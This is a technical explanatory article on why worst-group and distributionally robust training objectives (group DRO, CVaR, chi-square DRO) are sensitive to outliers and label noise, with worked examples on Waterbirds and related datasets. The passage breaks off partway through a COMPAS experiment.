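# Why worst-group training objectives are sensitive to outliers, and robust methods that need no group labels

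## Groups, worst-group accuracy and outliers

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training makes it accurate on average, but a classifier that is right 97% of the time may still be wrong on almost half of some small, recognisable part of the data, such as photographs taken in an unusual setting. Worst-group training tries to fix this by minimizing the error on whichever part of the data has the highest error. Bad data, such as a photograph with the wrong label, also produces high error, so an objective that concentrates on high error will also concentrate on bad data unless it uses something other than the size of the error to distinguish bad data from poorly learned groups.

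### A bird classifier that goes by the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, an image dataset that much of this literature uses as its running example. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and pasted each one onto a background of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (everything else). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background, so a model can classify nearly all the training images correctly from the background alone.

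Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an ordinary network on the 4,795 training images and measured its test accuracy on each combination of bird and background. The table compares these results with those of a rule that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

| Combination | Training images | Share | Background rule | Kumar's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
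| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 93.6% |

The background rule classifies 4,555 of the training images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. A trained network does better because it also learns something about birds, but it makes its errors on the same kinds of images. Sagawa and colleagues found that such a network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

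Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Kumar's network gets 85.8% of the test images right because the test set divides each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Weighting the same four group accuracies by the training proportions gives an average of 97.0%.

### Groups and the worst-group risk

Each row of the table is a group, meaning a subset of the data on which performance is measured separately. Here, each group combines a class with an attribute (the background). A group label records which group an example belongs to. It differs from the class label, and most datasets lack it. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are minority groups, which are valid groups with few training examples.

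The link between background and class is a spurious correlation: it holds in most of the training data and fails in some groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the condition as

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}),$$

where $y$ is the class, $a$ the attribute, and $x_{\text{core}}$ the features that actually determine the class. At test time the two sides are equal, so the class no longer carries any extra information about the attribute.

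A spurious correlation does harm when the proportions of the groups change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) calls this subpopulation shift. The training data is a mixture $\sum_g \pi_g P_g$ of group distributions $P_g$, and the test data is a mixture $\sum_g \pi'_g P_g$ of the same distributions in different proportions. Since nobody knows the future proportions, a cautious designer considers the worst case, a test set drawn entirely from the group where the model is least accurate. The model's accuracy on that group is its worst-group accuracy.

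Three other datasets are often used, and some define their groups differently from Waterbirds. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Crossing hair colour with gender gives four groups, the smallest of which is blond men, with 1,387 photographs. CivilComments has 448,000 online comments to classify as toxic or non-toxic, and its 16 groups cross these two classes with eight identities such as female, Muslim or Black. Most comments mention none of these identities, but the groups overlap because a comment can mention several. In COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups (White, Others, Male, Female) that do not depend on the class.

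Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight between them. The worst-group risk takes a maximum where ERM takes an average:

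$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Here the 56 images count for as much as the 3,498, provided they are the group with the highest loss.

### Group DRO

Minimizing this risk is a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which replaces the single training distribution with a whole set of distributions, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst member of the set:

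$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ L(\theta, Q),$$

where $L(\theta, Q)$ is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from $Q$. Everything depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. A very wide set guards against test distributions that would never occur, and the resulting model is needlessly pessimistic. In group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of $m$ known groups and nothing else. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. The supremum over mixtures therefore equals the maximum over groups. (Without group labels this construction is unavailable, and the usual substitutes are CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of examples, and chi-square DRO, which takes the worst reweighting within a set distance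 of the data.)

To train a network this way, write the objective with explicit group weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that sum to 1:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \big(q_1 L(\theta, P_1) + \dots + q_m L(\theta, P_m)\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between the two sides of this problem. In its simplest form, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, and an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
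3. Take a gradient step on the model in proportion to the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of the second step to the whole dataset at once, using a group's average loss instead of the loss on one example. In both versions the weights compound. Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and the loss on one group stays higher than the loss on another by 1. After 500 updates to each, the ratio of their weights has grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Normally the extra weight brings down the loss on the higher-loss group and the gap closes, but this does not happen if that loss cannot come down. For convex losses the method provably converges, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, but there is no such guarantee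 for neural networks.

Group DRO also has a limitation unrelated to outliers. A large network can fit every training image, including rare ones, and once every training loss is close to zero, there is no worst group left to upweight. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Group DRO did better than ERM when they prevented a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping early. With the penalty, it reached 86.7% on CelebA, against 37.8% for ERM. After a wider search over settings, it reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Much of the gain on Waterbirds does not require adaptive weights, since drawing each group equally often during training gives 88.0%.

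### Outliers

So far every training example has been a valid one. Zhai and colleagues drop that assumption with a contamination model from robust statistics, due to Peter Huber:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\tilde{P}.$$

Each training example comes from the clean distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $\tilde P$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Examples from $\tilde P$ are outliers, and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate, which must be below one half. The goal is to achieve low worst-group risk on $P$ using training examples from the mixture $P_{\text{train}}$.

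$\tilde P$ can be any distribution, including images with wrong class labels (label noise), corrupted files or pictures of something else entirely. The formula can therefore also describe a dataset with no bad images. It fits the Waterbirds training set if $P$ is the two large groups, $\tilde P$ is the two minority groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the waterbirds on land are a group or contamination. We treat them as a group because we already know that a waterbird photographed on land is still a waterbird.

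Waterbirds contains real outliers. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate of CUB's species labels at about 4%, though presumably many of those errors confuse similar species and leave the waterbird label intact. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the script that built Waterbirds labelled two landbirds, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, as waterbirds, because it finds terns by searching species names for "tern", which also occurs in "Western". Two of CUB's 200 species make up roughly 118 of its 11,788 images. If backgrounds fell at random within each class, one would expect two or three of the 56 training images labelled as waterbirds on land to show these landbirds. A model that has learned to recognise the birds properly will have a high loss on those images.

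### Why high loss is ambiguous

Training should give minority examples more weight than their numbers warrant and outliers less, but an example's loss is a poor way to tell them apart.

There is an optimistic calculation by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Suppose that 95% of examples have the usual background for their class and that a model's prediction follows the background 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the share of minority examples among the model's errors is

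$$\frac{0.98\times 0.05}{0.98\times 0.05 + 0.02\times 0.95} \approx 0.72,$$

which is 14 times their share of the data. On these numbers, a search for high-loss examples is a good way to find minority groups.

But the calculation assumes correct class labels. Suppose a model predicts from the background alone, and a random 5% of the labels are flipped. Its errors are then correctly labelled minority examples ($0.95\times0.05$ of the data) and mislabelled majority examples ($0.05\times0.95$), in equal numbers. At 10% label noise, the mislabelled examples among its errors outnumber the correctly labelled ones by about two to one. No threshold on the loss can separate the two kinds of error. For example, a waterbird on land and a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" have the same loss, because they share a recorded label and a type of background, and the model does not use the bird itself.

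In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it had group labels for the whole training set. Noise on that scale would hurt most methods, but their own method, which weights images by their similarity to a small, clean validation set instead of by their loss, still reached 85.3% with the same noise.

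Loss may be more informative when tracked over time. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training while minority examples have consistently high ones, so a rule that repeatedly picks the highest losses will settle on the minority. The paper uses this argument to explain why one such rule kept its advantage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at 10% and 20% random label noise. The meadowlarks are a harder case because every picture of the species has the same wrong label, so there is no obvious reason for their losses to be erratic.

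### Four levels of group information

Group labels would settle part of the problem, because a small group that somebody has defined on purpose is at least not an accident of the data. They are often missing. Lokhande and colleagues point out that people may decline to reveal their gender or race, and that a medical class such as lung cancer can contain subtypes that would take great effort to label. Methods therefore differ in how much group information they use:

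1. Group labels on all the training data. Group DRO requires this.
2. Group labels on a validation set only. A validation set is held-out data for choosing settings, such as the learning rate or the moment to stop, and it is usually much smaller than the training set (1,199 images for Waterbirds). Some methods also fit part of the model on it.
3. Pseudo-groups, which an algorithm assigns in place of a human annotator, for example by clustering the network's internal features.
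4. No group information at all, either for training or for choosing settings.

Real cases can fall between these categories. For example, Lokhande and colleagues study training sets in which only some examples have group labels. Methods can build pseudo-groups with or without a labelled validation set, and the quality of these groups varies a great deal. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), labels from the automatic tool SpRAy were as little as 20% accurate for minority groups.

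Papers often use "without group labels" both for methods that use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings and for methods that use no group information at all. This difference can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. "Just train twice" (JTT) gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong. In the comparison in *SAGE* (2026), JTT has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when a validation set with group labels is available for choosing its settings, and 40.6% when it is not.

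## Worst-case training when group labels are missing

A designer without the group labels that group DRO needs may still be willing to assume that every group that matters makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Training can then protect against the worst case over every reweighting of the examples that could pick out a group of that size. This protection is cruder because the reweightings include far more than the real groups. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 examples, and nearly all of them correspond to no recognisable group.

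### Two ambiguity sets and their duals

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ its weight relative to ERM. Under ERM every $w_i$ is 1, and in any reweighting the weights are non-negative and average 1. CVaR adds a cap of $1/\alpha$ on each weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le \frac1\alpha,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i w_i = 1.$$

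The maximum comes from giving the highest losses the full weight $1/\alpha$ until the total weight is used up. This happens after $\alpha n$ examples, so the maximum is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the same set as exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

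Chi-square DRO puts no cap on individual weights. It limits their mean squared distance from 1:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\chi^2} = \max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i (w_i-1)^2\le r,\ \ w_i\ge 0,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The formulas here follow *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which defines the chi-square divergence without a factor of ½ and sets the radius to $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Zhai and colleagues include the ½ and halve the radius, so both conventions give the same set of distributions.

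Each maximization over $n$ weights has a dual, which is an equivalent minimization over a single number η. The derivation is short. Because the weights average 1, any η satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i \;=\; \eta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+,$$

where $(t)_+$ means $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For CVaR, replace each $w_i$ on the right by its cap. For chi-square DRO, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using the fact that the average of $w_i^2$ is at most $1+r$. The best choice of η turns both inequalities into equalities:

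$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\},\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\chi^2}=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

(In the dual that Hashimoto and colleagues print, the constant is $\sqrt{1+2(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, which belongs to the convention with the ½. At α = 0.05 that makes it 26.9 instead of 19.0. The result is still an upper bound, just a looser one.)

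Examples with losses below the threshold η have no weight, so the model could do somewhat worse on them without changing the objective. Under CVaR, η is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α of examples, and all examples above it have the same weight. Under chi-square DRO, the weight is proportional to $\ell_i-\eta$, so an example twice as far above the threshold counts twice as much. If $r$ is small, η can fall below every loss, and then the chi-square risk is the average loss plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the losses.

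Each training step computes the losses on a batch, finds the worst-case weights and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. For CVaR at α = 0.05 with a batch of 100, only the five examples with the highest losses contribute to the gradient. Levy, Carmon and colleagues showed in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) that the CVaR of a random batch of size $n$ underestimates the CVaR of the full dataset on average, by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. For chi-square DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues instead fix η, minimize the average of $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2$ by ordinary gradient descent, and tune η as a hyperparameter.

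### Why the bound holds

Suppose every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, with α no greater than ½, and let $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Then

$$\max_g \mathcal{R}_g\ \le\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\chi^2},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The proof, which follows Zhai and colleagues, only checks which reweightings belong to which set:

1. Take a group $g$ that makes up a fraction $p_g\ge\alpha$ of the data. Giving its members weight $1/p_g$ and everyone else weight 0 produces exactly $\mathcal{R}_g$.
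2. These weights average 1, and none exceeds $1/\alpha$. They are therefore in the CVaR set, and since CVaR is the maximum over that set, it is at least $\mathcal{R}_g$. This holds for every group, including the worst.
3. Now take any weights in the CVaR set. Each $w_i-1$ lies between −1 and $1/\alpha-1$. Because α is at most ½, the upper limit is at least 1, so $(w_i-1)^2\le(1/\alpha-1)^2$ for every example and hence on average.
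4. The chi-square set therefore contains the whole CVaR set, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

Nothing in the argument requires the groups to be disjoint or the designer to know how many there are.

Step 3 gives a larger radius than necessary because it treats every example as if it had the most extreme weight. An argument in Levy and colleagues gives a tighter bound. The average of $w_i^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average of $w_i$, so the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ is at most $1/\alpha-1$. At α = 0.05, a radius of 19 is therefore enough, while the usual formula gives 361. Spreading all the weight evenly over $m$ of $n$ examples produces a divergence of $n/m-1$, so in a dataset of 1,000, a radius of 19 lets all the weight fall on as few as 50 examples, and a radius of 361 lets it fall on as few as three.

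### A clean example and a loose one

Take 1,000 examples without any outliers. A model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 950 majority examples and 2.0 on each of 50 minority examples. The average loss is

$$\frac{950\times0.1+50\times2.0}{1000}=0.195,$$

which looks healthy. The worst 5% of examples are exactly the 50 minority examples, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.0, the minority's own loss. The chi-square risk is also 2.0, at either radius, since no reweighting can push an average above the highest loss. Here the objective has found the minority without group labels.

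It did so partly because α was right. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth would include 50 majority examples and CVaR would drop to 1.05, well below the minority's loss. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the minority is smaller than α. Choosing α too small preserves the guarantee but enlarges the ambiguity set. Duchi and Namkoong consider how best to choose the set an open problem. One of their rules of thumb is to split the data into five parts by outcome value and pick the settings that do best on the worst held-out part.

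They also prove that, in one case, the method recovers the answer that group labels would have given. Several populations have different centres but the same noise, and the task is to pick one point with low squared distance to the data. Minimizing the average loss gives the overall mean, which lies close to the largest population. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution approaches the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any centre.

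This works because the populations differ only in where they are. It fails if the losses on the 1,000 examples change so that every minority example has a loss of 0.5, while 50 of the majority examples have a loss of 1.9 and the other 900 have a loss of 0. The majority's average is still 0.1 and the worst-group risk is 0.5, but CVaR at α = 0.05 is now 1.9 and comes entirely from the majority. The minority falls below the threshold and gets no weight, so training on this objective would favor the group that is already better off. The inequality still holds (0.5 is less than 1.9), but it is of little use. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound is generally tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them, and loose when a group with a low average loss has a tail of high losses about as large as the smallest group.

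Losses on real data usually vary a lot within groups, because some photographs are blurred and some comments are sarcastic. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a related criticism of DRO over a general ambiguity set. The worst case in such a set can come from corrupted inputs and labels within each demographic group, and the bound then doesn't measure the effect of changing the mix of groups.

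### The objection from 0-1 loss

The looseness is most severe for accuracy. Accuracy corresponds to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so all errors count equally and the loss can't help distinguish minority examples from other errors. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under this loss, DRO over an f-divergence ball (a family that includes the chi-square set) ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM.

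The quickest way to see why is a parallel result for CVaR, from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Let $e$ be a classifier's error rate. If $e$ is below α, the worst fraction α contains all the errors and some correct answers, and its average loss is $e/\alpha$. Otherwise it contains only errors. So

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\ e/\alpha\},$$

and the groups have dropped out entirely. Imagine two classifiers that each make 20 errors on the 1,000 examples. One makes all of them on the minority, for a minority error rate of 40%. The other makes all of them on the majority, for a worst-group error rate of 2.1%. CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.4 for both.

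Chi-square DRO is no better. The standard deviation of a 0-1 loss is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so the risk is $e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$ until it reaches 1 at $e=1/(1+r)$. With the usual radius for α = 0.05, any classifier that is wrong more than 0.28% of the time has a worst-case error of 100%. Even CVaR is uninformative on Waterbirds. Kumar's network misclassifies 3.0% of images at the training proportions, and the smallest group is 1.2% of the data, so the CVaR bound on worst-group error is 100%, while the actual error is 42.7%.

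The equivalence has conditions. It holds where the worst-case risk is below 1, since classifiers that have reached 1 are tied, and it concerns the 0-1 loss, which nobody trains on directly because it has no useful gradient. Training uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues have two further results for that case:

- Suppose the model can represent any function, the true distribution is known, and the loss is one of the standard ones. Then DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate possible classifier for the training distribution, which is also what ERM gives.
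- For a restricted model and finite data in binary classification, any stationary point of DRO (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, meaning one whose gradient is larger where the loss is high. The exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss in this sense.

Under the second result, DRO could still improve worst-group accuracy, because ERM with a steeper loss can produce a different classifier from ERM with the original loss. But the theory gives no reason to expect an improvement, and a steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers.

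Their diagnosis is that the adversary (the imagined opponent who picks the weights) has too much freedom, because it can set the weight of each example separately. In their remedy the user sorts the data into categories, and the adversary can change only how common each category is. The distribution within a category stays fixed. For a small chi-square radius $\delta$, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{R}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\Big(\sum_z p_z(\mathcal{R}_z-\mathcal{R})^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

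where $\mathcal{R}$ is the overall risk, and $p_z$ and $\mathcal{R}_z$ are the share and risk of category $z$. This has the same form as the small-radius formula for chi-square DRO, except that the standard deviation is now taken across categories instead of individual examples. Under 0-1 loss, that is enough to tell the two classifiers with 20 errors apart.

Hu and colleagues compared the three approaches with linear models on eight datasets. Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight. In a second experiment, they merged the original classes of four datasets into broader ones, used the original classes as categories, and measured error under the worst change in category proportions. Unstructured DRO again did worse than ERM on all four, and structured DRO did best. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case error was 52.1% for ERM, 60.1% for unstructured DRO and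 43.0% for structured DRO, though structured DRO also raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%. The test favours structured DRO, which trains against the same shift that the test measures. A more important limitation is that it needs the categories. Hu and colleagues suggest using class labels, or the time and place of collection, when nothing better is available, but the method doesn't help a designer who has no useful metadata.

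*Boosted CVaR Classification* keeps the full ambiguity set and randomizes the classifier. Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Picking one of them at random for each prediction still gives 90% accuracy, but no example has an expected loss above 0.2, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model with the same accuracy. Randomizing only helps if the models make errors on different examples, so the method trains them in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) instead restricts the adversary to subpopulations defined by the inputs.

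### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had a particular reason to want protection without group labels. Their paper concerns services such as speech recognition, where the provider often doesn't know its users' demographics and retrains the model on data from whoever is still using it. A group that the model serves badly tends to leave, which leaves less data from that group for the next round of training. They model this as

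$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k)+b_k,$$

where $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals, and ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises.

ERM can make such a system unfair even when it starts out fair, because the fair solution can be unstable to small disturbances. In one of their examples, two equal groups want the values −1 and 1, the service offers a single number θ, and the loss is squared distance. ERM sets θ to the mean, 0, which treats both groups alike. Now let the retention function be $\nu(x)=e^{-x}$ and suppose one group's share happens to rise to $\tfrac12+\delta$. The mean moves towards that group by $2\delta$, its loss falls to about $1-4\delta$, and the other group's rises to about $1+4\delta$. More of the favoured group then stays, and the imbalance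 grows by a factor of $3/e$, or about 1.10, in each round, even though new users keep joining both groups at a steady rate.

Chi-square DRO counters this by keeping an upper bound on every group's risk low. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the bound stays under a certain level, no group's share falls below the assumed minimum. That level depends on the retention function and the rate of new arrivals, which a provider may not know, so the researchers tested the method experimentally.

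The first experiment simulated two clusters of users and trained a linear classifier. There was a boundary that worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. Under ERM, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% when the minority made up only 1% of the data. Although this is a classification task, the result doesn't contradict the first of Hu and colleagues' results for smooth losses, because that result assumes an unlimited model class and a linear model is far from that.

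In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets that an earlier project had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English, varying the mix of the two. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised the median satisfaction of the minority-dialect users from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but slightly worsened results for the majority.

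These results are encouraging, but the departures were simulated from survey answers, and the workers were assigned a dialect to type, whether or not it was their own. Unexpectedly, the minority-dialect users ended up more satisfied than the majority under DRO. Comments from the workers suggest that they particularly valued correct completions of slang, so some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people like in an autocomplete system. The setting is also favourable for the bound, since the two dialects differ in vocabulary and a model trained mostly on one would have systematically higher losses on the other.

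Hashimoto and colleagues advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss minority it protects may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They also noted that DRO emphasises the examples that classical robust statistics discards. An adversary could create high-loss examples that resemble a minority group, and ordinary noise also loosens the bound. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, a question that Zhai and colleagues later took up with DORO.

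## How outliers and noisy groups take over the objective

In the clean dataset of 1,000 examples, CVaR at α = 0.05 selected exactly the 50 minority examples (loss 2.0) and none of the 950 majority examples (loss 0.1), but a few wrong labels are enough to change which examples it selects.

### Ten wrong labels in a thousand

CVaR gives every example in the worst fraction α the same share of the total weight, $1/(\alpha n)$. At a contamination rate of ε there are about $\varepsilon n$ outliers, so if they all land in the tail, their combined share is

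$$\varepsilon n\times\frac{1}{\alpha n}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

Under ERM, outliers that make up a fraction ε of the data receive a fraction ε of the weight. CVaR can multiply that weight by $1/\alpha$, the same boost it is meant to give a group of size α. Once ε reaches α, outliers can receive all the weight.

Now give ten of the majority examples wrong labels, and suppose the loss on each rises to 5.0. The worst 50 examples are then the ten mislabelled ones and 40 from the minority, so

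$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{10\times5.0+40\times2.0}{50}=2.6.$$

The mislabelled examples are 1% of the data, but they have 20% of the weight and contribute 38% of the objective's value. They displace ten minority examples, whose weight falls to zero. With 50 wrong labels instead of ten, the objective would be 5.0 and the minority would have no weight, compared with 5% under ERM.

Suppose all the inputs look alike to a model, so it can only choose a single probability $p$ for the correct class, and 1% of the labels are wrong. ERM sets $p$ to 0.99. CVaR at α = 0.05 puts 20% of the weight on the wrong labels, so it minimizes $-0.8\log p-0.2\log(1-p)$, and the best $p$ is 0.8. In general, if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the solution is $p=1-\varepsilon/\alpha$ until ε reaches α/2. Beyond that point $p$ stays at ½, and the model no longer favours either class. At α = 0.05, this happens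 once 2.5% of the labels are wrong.

Up to that point the model still predicts the right class, but less confidently, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' result that DRO with an unrestricted model can make the same predictions as ERM. A model with limited capacity may lose accuracy earlier, because it has to fit the wrong labels with the same parameters it uses for everything else.

### Chi-square weights and unbounded losses

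Chi-square DRO is more exposed to outliers than CVaR. The largest share of weight an adversary can put on a set of examples equals the worst-case risk for a loss that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. The formulas for the 0-1 loss therefore give a maximum share of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon+\sqrt{r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ for chi-square DRO, both capped at 1. The table shows these maximum shares for α = 0.05, with both the tight radius (19) and the usual one (361).

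| Outliers among 1,000 examples | ERM | CVaR | Chi-square, r = 19 | Chi-square, r = 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 20% | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CVaR gives outliers the maximum weight once they have the highest losses, however high those losses are. Chi-square weights are proportional to $\ell_i-\eta$, so they also depend on the size of the losses. In the example with ten wrong labels and a radius of 19, $\eta$ is just below 0.1. Each mislabelled example then has about 2.6 times the weight of a minority example, and the ten together have 34% of the total weight. The objective rises from 2.0 to 3.0. If the loss on the wrong labels were 10 instead of 5, their share would be 41% and the objective would be 4.9. At the usual radius, the ten wrong labels get all the weight, even at a loss of 5.

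Losses this high are ordinary because cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, has no upper limit. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 13.5%, 5.0 to 0.7%, and 13.8 to one in a million. As a model learns to recognise landbirds, it assigns a lower probability to the label "waterbird" on a mislabelled landbird, so the loss on that image rises. Better learning therefore makes some outliers stand out more, while lowering the losses on valid minority examples.

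Under ERM, one example can affect the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) only to a limited degree, even though the cross-entropy loss is unbounded. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is never more than 1 in size, however wrong the prediction. CVaR multiplies this slope by up to $1/\alpha$. Chi-square DRO multiplies it by a factor that grows with the loss, and this factor has no upper limit when η is fixed, as in the training method of Hashimoto and colleagues.

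Robust statistics instead reduces the influence of outliers. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) recount how Huber made the estimate of a mean less sensitive to outliers in 1964 by replacing the squared loss with one that is quadratic near zero and linear beyond a threshold. On a confidently wrong prediction, cross-entropy already grows roughly linearly in the logit, and chi-square DRO squares it, so the penalty grows roughly quadratically.

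The pattern isn't peculiar to chi-square. For any smooth f-divergence and a small radius, Blanchet and colleagues show that the adversary raises the weight of examples with above-average losses and lowers the rest, in proportion to the distance from the average. They contrast two ways of using a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions near the observed data:

$$\min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}L(\theta,Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}L(\theta,Q).$$

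DRO uses the pessimistic form on the left to prepare for a harmful change in the distribution after training. Robust statistics can use the optimistic form on the right to find a cleaner distribution near data that is assumed to be already corrupted. The pessimistic form therefore increases the weight of a high-loss example, while the optimistic form reduces it. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) warn in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that using f-divergence sets for contaminated data can make the effect of outliers worse.

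### Removing the hardest fifth of COMPAS

The arithmetic shows what outliers can do, but not whether they are what goes wrong on real data. Zhai and colleagues investigated this on COMPAS, the dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend. Their experiment had four stages:

1. They trained a small two-layer network on the 5,049 training examples with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.
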